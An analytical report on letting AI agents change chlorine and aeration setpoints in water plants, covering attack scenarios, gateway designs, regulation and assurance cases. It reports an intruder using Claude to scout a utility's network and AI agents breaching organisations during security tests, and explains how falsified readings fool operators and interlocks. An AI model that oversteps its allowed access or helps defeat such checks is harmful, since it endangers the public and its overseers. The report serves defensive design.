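*Agentic AI In The Water Sector* (Dhanasekar and Moskovitz, 2026) proposes giving agents write access. Dhanasekar works for the engineering consultancy Brown & Caldwell, and Moskovitz for the Smart Water Networks Forum, an industry body whose members include technology suppliers. In their main example, an agent at a wastewater plant forecasts a heavy load two hours ahead. It raises the oxygen level early, while electricity is cheap, by sending a new setpoint straight to the PLC. It then logs the change and the reason for it, so that a manager can review them later.

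Dhanasekar and Moskovitz give two main reasons. First, agents could ease the sector's staff shortage by taking over some of the work. Second, they could combine information from operations, maintenance, energy markets and office systems, whereas a conventional controller usually optimises one process. The second reason is plausible, but it doesn't show that the agent should send the setpoint. A conventional optimiser can already use load forecasts and electricity prices, and an agent could gather unusual information for it.

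They also describe how agents could fail. Two agents with different goals, such as steady pressure and low energy use, might keep overriding each other. An agent might misread a sensor, conclude that firefighters need water, and drain a tank. As a safeguard, they propose that a human approve every action at first. As trust builds, the utility could let the agent act alone within strict limits. They suggest letting it adjust chemical dosing by up to 10% either way and requiring approval for anything more.

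That limit needs more detail before a plant could use it for chlorine dosing. Suppose the example plant adds 2.5 mg/L of chlorine and the river water uses up 1.5 mg/L, leaving a residual of 1.0 mg/L. A 10% cut reduces the dose to 2.25 mg/L, but the residual falls by 25%, to 0.75 mg/L. If the rule allows 10% per change, a second cut leaves a residual of about 0.53 mg/L and a disinfection value of 21 mg·min/L, below the 29 needed for water at 5°C. The PLC's limit on the residual itself would prevent it from falling that far.

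CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can fabricate plausible information. They don't specify whether an ordinary setpoint change counts as a safety decision, but they define safety as physical safety and include chemical delivery among the systems that can hurt people. By that definition, deciding how far the chlorine residual may fall is a safety decision, though choosing between two residuals within an independent safety limit arguably isn't.

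The aeration example may be compatible with that sentence, because a poor oxygen setpoint usually wastes electricity or worsens treatment over hours. It still fits badly with the rest of the guidance, which tells owners to limit AI control without a human in the loop. A utility that wanted to try agent control would have a better case for aeration than for chlorine if the oxygen limits were set in the PLC, where the agent couldn't change them.

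### What utilities actually use

Dhanasekar and Moskovitz cite forerunners of the agents they propose. VA SYD, a utility in southern Sweden, uses AI to rank suspected leaks. DC Water, in Washington, uses generative AI to summarise suppliers' responses and procurement documents, but people make the purchases. Another example is the aeration project at Cuxhaven, which Xylem describes as decision support.

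Suppliers use the word "agentic" for products that advise people. In *Simplifying Complexity* (2026), the software company Delta Bravo says Aquaspec, its agentic product for water utilities, provides treatment strategies, compliance documents and guidance for operators. The company doesn't say that Aquaspec can write to a PLC.

None of these examples is a language-model agent that changes a setpoint on a working plant. One may exist without a public account, but so far the proposal has no published operating record. The long run at Yokkaichi doesn't provide one, because that controller chose two valve positions from plant readings and had no email, documents or other tools.

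### Approval based on false data

An operator can still approve a dangerous proposal after checking it carefully if the evidence is false. An intruder could make the plant's data show 10°C when the river is at 5°C, the same error a stuck thermometer could cause. If the agent then recommends 0.65 mg/L, the operator will find that this is the correct minimum setpoint for 10°C and approve it, although water at 5°C needs more. Neither better training nor a more accurate model would help.

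A PLC with its own thermometer could reject the setpoint if nobody has altered its program. Attackers have altered the programs of real controllers. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with six other agencies and updated in July, describes intruders who falsified the data on operators' screens. They also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without alerting anyone. At one site, they left the normal control program running but overrode the part that kept the process within safe limits.

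Deliberate falsification also invalidates the usual calculation for duplicate instruments, which assumes that they fail independently. Suppose each of two thermometers gives a false, dangerously high reading on one day in 1,000, at random. Both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. But if an intruder alters the screen that displays them on one day in 10,000, the operator will see two matching false readings 100 times as often as random faults would produce them. The operator at Oldsmar could see the wrong setpoint, but an intruder who controls the screen can hide that too.

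The best check is one that doesn't pass through the same network, such as testing the water by hand. Even a test every four hours would be too slow to protect every customer, so the plant would still need an interlock with its own analyser and no network connection.

More autonomy can make the problem worse by adding connections to the plant and removing people who might notice something odd, but the connections matter more than the level of autonomy. A small dosing model that acts on its own from an isolated computer inside the plant may be less exposed than an internet-connected model that only gives advice but needs remote access to plant data.

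### The attacks of 2026

In July 2026, attackers hit water systems in at least 12 US states. On 26 and 27 July they reached equipment at more than 30 systems in Minnesota, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Braham's treatment plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use less water until the plant restarted. Plymouth lost communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but kept them running manually. The US government has tentatively attributed the wider series of attacks to Iran. Officials have not publicly linked the Minnesota attacks to the FBI's warning, and no published account attributes them to a failure of a utility's own AI.

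Manual operation limited the harm in Plymouth, but some utilities no longer have enough staff for it. New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026) cites the treatment superintendent in Concord, whose plant has less than half the staff it would need to run offline. A plant like this could probably operate by hand through a short emergency, but a long one would exhaust its staff. If a utility uses agents to cut staffing further, it becomes less able to operate by hand while depending more on the network.

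Attackers have used AI in other cases. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. The intruder was already in the utility's office network and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude identified a server connected to the plant's control systems as a valuable target, although the intruder had not previously shown interest in them. The attempt to get into that server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

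Dragos concluded that the AI added no new methods of attacking industrial equipment but cut days or weeks of work to hours. Dragos has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells security products to industrial companies, but its account is restrained. The company says it has not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in real attacks.

US agencies issued a broader warning in August. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) and four partners reported that attackers were using AI to write tools aimed at Siemens controllers in water, energy and other sectors. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. The advisory doesn't name the attackers. The targeted models include safety controllers, so a utility can't assume that an interlock is out of attackers'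 reach just because it runs on a separate controller.

In Monterrey and in the Siemens campaign, it was the attackers who used AI. These cases are a reason to defend the plant's network whether or not the utility uses AI, but they don't show how often a utility's own agent would make a mistake. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, and Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to an August report by the AI evaluation group METR and Anthropic's own disclosure in July. Those systems were working on hacking tasks and were not running a plant, so the cases are weak evidence of how an agent controlling chlorine would behave. They suggest, however, that a utility should enforce an agent's limits through network design and account permissions rather than rely on written instructions.

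### Keeping the agent outside the control network

CISA's preferred design sends data out of the control network without giving the AI standing access back in. At the example plant, it could work as follows:

1. A server inside the control network copies selected readings to a gateway every five minutes.
2. The gateway passes them to a database on the office network. Its hardware can send data only outwards.
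3. The agent reads the database and writes its recommendation on an office screen.
4. The operator compares the recommendation with the plant's own readings and, if satisfied, types the setpoint into SCADA.

NSA also recommends one-way gateways for historian connections where appropriate. With this design, an agent can read data, draft work orders and advise the operator, but it can't write to the PLC. An approval button that sends the agent's setpoint to the PLC wouldn't work either, because it also needs a path back into the control network. Operators would find it tedious to type in a setpoint every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, so the plant could leave those changes to the dosing model, on a computer inside the control network, and use the agent for occasional advice.

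A one-way gateway prevents someone who takes over the agent from using it to reach the pumps directly, but it doesn't stop an intruder from falsifying readings before they leave the plant. The agent then receives the false values and may persuade the operator to act on them.

The design also makes it easier to disconnect the plant during an attack. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that on 28 July, CISA and agencies from Australia, Britain and Canada advised operators to prepare to isolate vital control systems and keep services going. An agent hosted outside the plant would be unavailable during isolation, so the utility should practise running without it.

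A utility may also acquire AI features without planning to. CISA notes that some OT devices now include AI that may need an internet connection, and advises owners to ask suppliers what the AI does, whether it can run on site and how to switch it off.

An agent should have its own account, separate from those of staff and ordinary machines. If it used the operator's login, the records would attribute its changes to the operator, and blocking the agent in an emergency would lock the operator out too. With a separate account, the utility can restrict the agent to the tools it needs and revoke its access at once.

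Separate identities also help staff spot intruders. NSA advises looking for activity at unusual hours and configuration changes without a matching work order. An agent that wrote to the PLC all night would make night-time changes look normal. The plant could let the agent's account change that one setpoint without raising an alarm and keep the alarm for everything else, but an intruder who took over the account could then change the setpoint unnoticed by the alarm.

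CISA recommends keeping a timestamped log of the AI's inputs and outputs. For an agent, the log should also record the documents it read, every tool it used, the version of the language model and who approved the result. Investigators can rerun a fixed dosing model on the same readings and get the same setpoint, but an agent might produce a different answer when rerun. The original record may therefore be the only evidence of what happened. The agent's user account should not have permission to edit the log. The PLC should separately record the setpoint it received, so that staff can check the agent's log against it.

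## What the law and official guidance require

The *Giardia* rule applies whether a person, a PID loop or a neural network chooses the chlorine setpoint, and a utility can't excuse a violation by blaming the software. Other rules include who must be available, what must shut down and which records the utility keeps. Some of these rules are law, and the rest are advice that a state or a contract can make compulsory.

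The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board, a group of officials from ten US states and Ontario, publishes the "Ten States Standards" for waterworks. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada.

| Rule or document | Status | Who acts | What they must or should do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
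| State drinking water rules, such as Pennsylvania's | Binding | Plant owners and certified operators | Install alarms and automatic shutdown, and keep an operator available | Already in force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding | Suppliers and users of AI safety components | Manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight, prove accuracy | 2 December 2027 |
| NERC standards | Binding | Operators of the high-voltage grid | Staff control rooms with certified people | Already in force |
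| UK water and workplace safety law | Binding | Water companies and employers | Disinfect effectively and reduce risks | Already in force |
| Ten States policy statement | Advisory unless a state adopts it | Owners who want to leave a surface water plant unattended | Meet 15 conditions | Before approval |
| Joint guidance from CISA and its partners | Advisory | Owners of OT | Follow four principles | No deadline |
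| NIST critical-infrastructure profile | Planned, voluntary | Operators of critical infrastructure | Manage AI risks and specify requirements to suppliers | No date set |

None of the binding rules in the table requires a person to approve each setpoint.

### Plants that run with nobody there

Rules for unattended plants are the nearest precedent for a model that acts at night, because nobody is present in either case when a fault begins. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012) includes a policy statement on surface water plants that run automatically or under remote control. The statement encourages automation that helps operators, but an owner who wants to leave a plant unattended has to submit an engineering report and satisfy 15 conditions.

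The conditions below follow the 2012 wording. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *10 States Standards* page lists a 2022 edition as current, so an owner applying now should check each condition against that edition. The right-hand column covers how well the main conditions would work for the example plant's chlorine model.

| Condition | Does it work for a learned controller? |
|---|---|
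| The report identifies every critical feature that the system monitors or operates, and what triggers a shutdown | Yes, if the list includes the model and the sensors it relies on |
| Every major alarm shuts the plant down, and the plant may not restart automatically | Yes, because the shutdown doesn't depend on the model |
| The control system can respond to minor alarms by making adjustments | Only with care, because an adjustment by the model may hide the fault |
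| Staff can operate all equipment manually | Yes, if they practise |
| A certified operator is on standby, can control the plant remotely and is within a reasonable response time | Yes, but "reasonable" has to reflect the 40-minute delay |
| A certified operator checks the plant on site every day | Partly, because a visit reveals a broken pump more easily than a poor setpoint |
| A manual gives step-by-step procedures for all water quality conditions | Partly, because nobody can list everything the model might do |
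| The plant completes a demonstration of at least six months with a certified operator on duty | Partly, because the model and the river may both change afterwards |
| Staff test critical components by creating faults, and check communications and controls weekly | Partly, because a few tests can't represent all the model's inputs |
| The plant stores enough treated water to meet demand and disinfection requirements during a shutdown | Yes |

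The conditions about physical equipment carry over best. If the interlock closes the example plant's outlet valve at night, the operator might take an hour to arrive and another hour to find the fault. Correctly dosed water then needs 40 minutes to pass through the contact tank. The utility therefore needs enough stored water to supply customers for 160 minutes. If the model causes more shutdowns, the plant will use that stored water more often.

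The demonstration period suits fixed logic better than a trained model. In a six-month demonstration from May to October, the model would choose about 17,500 setpoints, but none for near-freezing water. The utility may also retrain the model the following spring, whereas an engineer can leave an ordinary PLC program unchanged once it has passed. None of the 15 conditions expressly requires a second demonstration after a software change.

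Deliberate fault tests have a similar limitation. Staff might feed the PLC a false reading of 0.7 mg/L to see whether the low-chlorine alarm sounds. An alarm with a fixed threshold that sounds at 0.7 will also sound at 0.6, but a learned model that passes two tests may still fail a third.

The manual is easier to adapt. It can't list each setpoint in advance, but it can specify which readings the operator should compare, when to switch the model off and which setpoint to use instead.

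The board's foreword sets a more lenient test for recently developed equipment in general. A state may accept such equipment after thorough trials in comparable full-scale plants, after a long enough pilot, or with a performance bond or similar protection for the owner. A supplier could therefore offer a bond instead of a trial, which would compensate the utility if the model failed but do little for customers who had already drunk the water.

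### How states make the conditions binding

The policy statement doesn't bind a utility until a state acts on it. According to the foreword, states have to adapt the standards to their own laws, and many states outside the group use them too.

The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires daily visits, standby operators, manual override of all treatment functions and an operations manual that covers alarms and fault tests. It also requires alarms, including one that sounds when a chemical feed goes above or below the desired range. For the example plant, an engineer would have to define that range independently of the model's setpoint.

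The *Automatic Equipment* (2019) section of the Illinois Administrative Code allows equipment to shut down a treatment process automatically, provided that people restart it. Plants that treat only groundwater, in processes not exposed to contamination, may also start automatically.

A state can instead adopt the board's text by reference. The Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality did this with specific sections of the 2018 edition. A newer edition doesn't normally change such a rule until the state adopts it, so the legally binding edition can be older than the current one.

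### Pennsylvania's rules in detail

Pennsylvania requires alarms and shutdown capability at surface water plants that sometimes run without staff present. *Safe Drinking Water; General Update and Fees*, published in the Pennsylvania Bulletin on 18 August 2018, set out the requirement and gave owners one year to comply unless the state's environment department approved another schedule in writing. The state wanted alarms to alert operators promptly to major treatment problems, and plants to shut down automatically if nobody could respond.

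Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Facilities operation* section, owners must test the alarms and shutdown equipment at least once a quarter and log the results. That is a significant improvement on an annual test. The example plant's interlock suffers a hidden dangerous failure once in 100 years on average, so quarterly tests would reduce its chance of failing when needed to

0.01 × 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.00125

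or 1 in 800, compared with 1 in 200 under annual tests.

The Code also accepts simulated shutdown tests, which avoid interrupting treatment. A simulation can show that the analyser and the logic would send a command to close the valve, but not that the valve would move. Suppose half of the dangerous failures are in the valve, and staff move it only once a year. The chance of failure is then

(0.005 × 0.25 ÷ 2) + (0.005 × 1 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.0031

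or about 1 in 320. A utility could satisfy the quarterly rule with simulations and still get less than half the protection of a full test.

If the alarm or shutdown equipment fails, the owner must keep the plant adequately staffed until the equipment works again. The owner must also tell the department as soon as possible about any failure that will take more than 24 hours to correct, and must finish the repair within five working days unless the department allows longer. A utility that cut its night shift because a model ran the plant would need enough people to cover nights for about a week.

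The 2018 rules also require a utility that filters surface water to consult the department before significantly changing its disinfection practices, so that the department can check that the plant still inactivates enough *Giardia*. Either letting a model choose setpoints between 0.9 and 1.2 mg/L or later lowering the bottom limit to 0.8 mg/L could be such a change, so a utility would be wise to ask the department about both beforehand.

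The March issue of the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *Drinking Water News* (2026) includes a reminder for operators to know their plant's alarm and shutdown setpoints.

### Can a model make a certified operator's decisions?

US states certify water operators through training, experience and examinations. The EPA's 1999 guidelines call for certification of everyone who makes process control decisions about water quality or quantity that affect public health. A state without an adequate certification programme can lose a fifth of its federal grant for drinking water projects.

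Choosing the chlorine residual is a process control decision. The Pennsylvania Code's *Process control decisions* section requires an available operator to make all such decisions, whether on site, remotely, through approved written procedures or by using a PLC. The code's *PLCs and SCADA* section goes further and lets an owner use a PLC or SCADA system to "make decisions regarding any process control activity". The available operator must monitor the system and be able to adjust it or direct someone else to do so. The plant also needs an emergency plan for making decisions when the system is out of service.

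These sections can be read in two ways when applied to the chlorine model. On the permissive reading, the model is part of the control system and may choose the setpoint while an operator monitors it. The wording does not limit a PLC or SCADA system to rules written by an engineer. On the restrictive reading, the operator makes the decision and the PLC only carries it out. That description fits a PID loop, whose response the operator can know in advance, but not a model whose setpoints nobody specified.

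The permissive reading fits the wording better, because the rule expressly lets the control system make decisions. It is most convincing for a model that runs within the SCADA system and less so for one on a supplier's cloud server, which isn't obviously a PLC or SCADA system. In either case, the operator has to do some real monitoring. An operator who has never learned what the model does, or can't override it, would not satisfy the rule.

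EPA's guidelines treat an operator as available if they are on site or can be contacted in time to take appropriate action. At the example plant, under-dosed water can reach the outlet in 40 minutes, so an operator an hour's drive away is available in practice only if they can close the outlet valve remotely or the interlock will close it.

The Pennsylvania Code's *Operation of multiple treatment systems* section lets one available operator make decisions for several plants. If the same PLC or SCADA system oversees more than one plant at once, the owner's management plan must show how people will make the remaining decisions and maintain continual staffing and monitoring. For the operator with ten chlorine models and 40 setpoint changes an hour, a plan that gave only a name and a telephone number would not be enough.

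### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 2 of the Act's Annex III covers AI systems intended for use as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III.

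Whether the chlorine model is high-risk depends on the meaning of "safety component". The 2024 text defines this as a component of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

The chlorine model probably doesn't meet the first test, because its purpose is to save chlorine and the interlock is there to stop unsafe water. But it does meet the second, because people may drink under-disinfected water if nothing blocks a setpoint that is too low. Under the wording of the definition, a model that sets the residual is therefore a safety component, and the utility should treat it as high-risk.

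The contrary reading relies on recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. The recital describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a system that monitors water pressure. The chlorine model isn't needed for the plant to function, but it doesn't protect anyone. A supplier could add that Annex III covers only systems intended as safety components, whereas this one is intended to cut costs.

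EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but don't let them override its articles, and the definition doesn't require a component to be protective. The argument about intention is also weaker than it looks, because the supplier intends the model to set the residual, which disinfects the water, whatever purpose the supplier states in its sales brochure.

A better objection is that the plant's other equipment limits the harm from the model's mistakes. If the PLC enforces its own minimum for current conditions, a faulty setpoint from the model would waste chlorine or trigger the fallback, but would not endanger anyone by itself. The definition doesn't specify whether to judge a component alone or together with the safeguards around it. A utility with strong, independent safeguards has a reasonable case that its model is outside the definition, but that case is weak if its limits stay the same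 all year regardless of conditions.

The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of high-risk uses, and these could settle which reading is correct. The 2026 amendment changed more than the dates, so a utility should check the definition in the amended text before relying on either reading.

The chlorine model can still be high-risk even if an operator decides whether to accept its recommendations. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a person's assessment. The advisory version of the model recommends the setpoint itself, so if operators accept nearly every recommendation, the supplier would struggle to show that the model doesn't materially influence their decisions. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

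The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems would apply to the model as follows.

| Subject | What the Act requires | At the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and repeat the process throughout the system's life | Include cold water, storms and a false analyser reading, and review the list after each incident |
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data suited to the place of use | Include winters and floods on this river |
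| Records | The system logs events automatically | Log readings, proposed setpoints, rejected setpoints and overrides |
| Human oversight | Overseers can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely | Stopping the model restores a safe conventional setpoint |
| Accuracy and robustness | Achieve a suitable level, declare it in the instructions and withstand errors and attacks | State the forecast error separately for cold and muddy water |

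The Act requires oversight measures to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a supervisor who can stop the system could be enough. Suppliers must also design the system so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone does little to prevent it.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops the system or supplies it under their own name, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider handles design, documentation and accuracy. The deployer follows the instructions, assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitors the system and suspends it if it becomes dangerous. If the waterworks' own engineers build the chlorine model, the utility is both provider and deployer. A utility that substantially modifies a purchased system can also become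 its provider.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is too short for a plant whose river water changes with the seasons. If an engineer discovers in September that the model under-dosed cold water in January, the January logs may be gone. The example plant should keep at least two winters of logs.

Providers of critical-infrastructure systems normally assess their own compliance, without an outside body examining the system first. For a large company, breaches of the main duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2024 text also sets short reporting deadlines for some serious incidents, including two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

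Systems already in use when the duties begin are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Under the 2024 text, however, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Many European waterworks are municipal, so they may not be able to keep an old model exempt indefinitely. The exemption also gives private utilities a reason to avoid redesigning a model that needs it.

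### Grid control rooms

NERC's standards became mandatory in the United States after the 2003 blackout. They mostly specify tasks and competence rather than particular software, so they apply to a control room whether or not it uses AI.

PER-003 requires grid operators to use NERC-certified staff in positions that perform real-time reliability tasks. A model can't hold a certificate, so it can't replace those staff. But the standard doesn't require them to approve each command. Automatic generation control already sends new output targets to power stations every few seconds while certified operators supervise it. A learned optimiser could work under a similar arrangement.

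Another standard, TOP-001, requires transmission operators to ensure that the grid's condition is assessed at least once every 30 minutes, including what would happen if an element failed. If a model changed the output of 200 batteries every five minutes, it could make six changes between one assessment and the next. A grid operator that assessed the grid only every 30 minutes would meet the standard, but it would not know whether the grid could survive a failure after each change. To know that, it would have to run the N-1 check before each change.

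NERC's cybersecurity standards may also cover the computer that runs the model. They apply to equipment whose failure or misuse would harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. That might include a controller that can command the batteries, though a forecasting tool on the office network might fall outside the definition. If the controller is covered, the grid operator would have to restrict access to it, record changes to its software and meet other security requirements.

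NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but it is advice and doesn't add to the reliability standards. Those standards generally don't cover the low-voltage networks that deliver electricity to homes, which US states regulate. A model that switches equipment in a town's distribution network may therefore face quite different rules from one that does the same job on the transmission grid.

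### Water and safety law in Britain

Britain has no general AI law, and its water and safety regulators apply existing duties to whatever technology a company uses. In England, the water quality regulations require water companies to disinfect the water, verify that disinfection works, and keep disinfection by-products as low as possible without compromising disinfection. The by-products duty gives a company a legal reason to want a model that avoids excess chlorine, but disinfection takes priority if the model lowers the dose too far.

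The Drinking Water Inspectorate enforces these rules in England and Wales. Supplying water unfit for people to drink is a criminal offence, although a company has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. The company running the example plant could make that defence much more easily with records of tests, limits and interventions than with an assurance from the model's supplier that it was accurate. The inspectorate also oversees the security of large water suppliers' network and information systems, so it may be as concerned about a model's remote connection as about the setpoint.

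The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates the risks that work creates for employees and the public. In its published approach to AI, HSE expects companies to assess the risk of any AI use that affects health and safety, then reduce that risk as far as is reasonably practicable, including the risk from cyberattacks. A company can reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, if the chlorine model could run the dosing pump against a closed valve, the company would find it hard to justify leaving a relief valve off the dosing line.

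This approach covers new kinds of AI without new legislation, but it gives companies less certainty than the 15 conditions for unattended American plants. Two competent companies might disagree about whether they could leave a plant unstaffed overnight, and learn which was right only from an inspection or an accident. The energy regulator Ofgem published good-practice guidance on AI in 2025, which leaves companies' existing legal duties in place.

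### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre led the joint guidance on AI in OT. They wrote it with the US National Security Agency and FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, five technology companies and some Australian infrastructure organisations contributed. Most of the technology companies sell security products, which may help explain why the guidance covers network security in more detail than process control.

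The guidance mainly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, although owners may also apply it to statistical models and fixed automation. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks to OT and the training that staff need.
2. Decide whether AI suits the particular job, and manage the data, suppliers and integration.
3. Set up governance, with clear responsibilities, testing and compliance checks.
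4. Build in oversight and failsafe arrangements.

Under the second principle, a utility would have to justify the chlorine model before deciding how to supervise it. CISA advises owners to consider whether an established technology already meets their need. The example plant could dose in proportion to flow and choose its residual from a table based on temperature and pH. If that saved nearly as much chlorine as the model, the model's extra saving might not cover the cost of testing and monitoring it.

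The guidance includes an imaginary assessment of AI that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance. The owner wants 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. Setting these targets before the purchase is useful, but the assessment lists only one risk, that staff might replace equipment too early. It leaves out the more dangerous error, a failure that the model doesn't predict. A similar assessment for the chlorine model should list under-dosing before wasted chemical.

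According to its disclaimer, the guidance is voluntary and does not override any existing obligation. But a utility can make parts of it binding on a supplier through a contract. CISA recommends terms that require the supplier to explain its AI features, restrict the supplier's use of plant data and let the operator disable the AI features under specified conditions. It also says suppliers should report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. For the chlorine model, a reporting term might require the supplier to tell every customer if one plant finds that the model makes errors in cold water.

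A contract doesn't transfer responsibility for safety to the supplier. The guidance states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and it recommends assigning roles clearly among data owners, model developers and users. It also warns that a regulator may require an audit trail that is difficult to produce for an AI system. A utility should check before installation whether it could reconstruct the system's decisions, because it can't recover readings that weren't saved.

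### NIST's planned profile

NIST is preparing a profile of its AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure. The framework is a voluntary method for managing AI risks throughout a system's life, and a profile adapts it to a particular sector or use. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note dated 7 April, outlines what the profile will cover.

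The profile is meant to help infrastructure operators choose risk management practices and explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. It will deal with old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources, all familiar to water utilities. Sheh and Stanley also say critical infrastructure needs deterministic behaviour (the same output for the same input), explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation.

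Several of the uses in the note involve a good deal of autonomy, such as agents that respond to cyberattacks by themselves within guardrails that people have tested, and robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers. The closest match to the chlorine model is an optimiser that degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts human supervisors. The example plant's fallback to the PID loop would fit that description if it also notified the operator.

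The concept note doesn't yet contain requirements that a utility could follow, and it sets no date for a draft. It doesn't specify how much testing would be enough, what error rate would be acceptable or when a person would have to approve an action. NIST invites utilities, suppliers, regulators and researchers to contribute examples and point out contradictions in existing guidance. Water utilities could usefully ask how the profile would treat a model that is retrained after an unattended plant's six-month demonstration, since the 2012 conditions leave that open.

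## Evidence required before AI controls equipment

A utility that wants to let a model change a setpoint needs to explain how its test results show that this is safe. Without that explanation, a regulator can't tell which conclusion each test supports or which tests are missing. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and railways set out this reasoning in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

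### A short assurance case for the chlorine model

An assurance case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the outlet valve closes within a minute". Evidence is a fact that bears on the claim, such as a record of 20 timed tests. The argument gives the reason the evidence supports the claim, such as that staff ran the tests at full water pressure. Engineers break a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence.

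For the example plant, the main claim could be that the model may change the setpoint without approval whenever the river is at 5°C or warmer, and that its mistakes will let under-disinfected water leave the plant no more than once in 1,000 years (an invented target). Four smaller claims support this main claim.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Any setpoint the PLC accepts disinfects the water well enough | The PLC calculates the minimum from temperature, pH and flow, without using the model | EPA's tables, a test of the contact time, tests of the PLC program |
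| 2. The plant returns to its PID loop if the model fails | The PLC checks each setpoint and doesn't need the model's computer | Fault tests with a frozen computer and a disconnected cable |
| 3. The interlock fails no more than 1 time in 200 | It has its own analyser, sample line and logic | Regular tests that move the valve, and records of past failures |
| 4. The model proposes a dangerous setpoint no more than twice a year | It forecasts accurately in the conditions in which it may act | Simulation, shadow mode and a limited trial |

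The PLC's limits run in the ordinary control system, so the plant counts them as stopping only nine dangerous setpoints in ten, even though claim 1 is stronger than that. The expected number of failures a year is then

2 × 1/10 × 1/200 = 1/1,000

Only claim 4 depends on how good the model is. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend much the same approach. If conventional systems limit the AI's inputs and outputs, a plant may be able to rely on the whole arrangement rather than on the AI.

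Claim 1 turns out to be false. The evidence for the 40-minute contact time is a tracer test, in which staff add a harmless chemical at the tank's inlet and measure when it reaches the outlet. They ran the test with the tank full. But the tank also stores water, and on busy mornings its level drops by 30%, which cuts the contact time to about 28 minutes. At 10°C the PLC accepts a setpoint of 0.65 mg/L, which now gives

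0.65 × 28 = 18.2 mg·min/L

when *Giardia* requires 21. The model has stayed within its limits, so no amount of testing the model would have revealed the problem.

The utility therefore adds a level sensor, and the PLC calculates the contact time from the water actually in the tank. On a busy morning at 10°C, this raises the lowest setpoint to 0.90 mg/L. The interlock's minimum must also rise, because it was based on the same 40 minutes. Staff also repeat the tracer test at the low level, because water may take a different path through a shallower tank.

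The main weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009 an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway had weakened the work on its safety case. At the example plant, an engineer who didn't help to build the system should try to prove each claim in the assurance case false.

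### The order of testing

CISA advises owners to start on equipment built for testing, where a rough imitation of the process lets them repeat tests quickly. They should then move to more realistic equipment that isn't running the plant, including hardware in the loop, which connects a real controller to a simulated process. The AI should go into the live plant for more tests only after sufficient testing on that equipment. CISA doesn't define "sufficient" or mention shadow mode.

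The plan below keeps CISA's order and adds stages. Its thresholds are invented. A utility should agree on its own thresholds with the regulator before testing begins, because a team that has seen the results can choose thresholds that the model passes.

| Stage | Pass | Stop | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Every hazard has a barrier that works without the model | A hazard has no such barrier | Keep the PID loop and redesign |
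| Data review | The records cover every season and river condition in which the model may act | Staff can't separate good readings from faulty ones | Keep the PID loop and collect more data |
| Simulation | No dangerous proposals in 10,000 simulated storms | The simulator misses the residual in past storms by more than 0.05 mg/L | Keep the PID loop and correct the simulator |
| Tests with real controllers | The PLC rejects every bad setpoint and restores the PID loop within a minute of each fault | One bad setpoint gets through | Correct the program and repeat every test |
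| Shadow mode | A year with at least ten storms and no dangerous proposals | One dangerous proposal | Disconnect the model and investigate |
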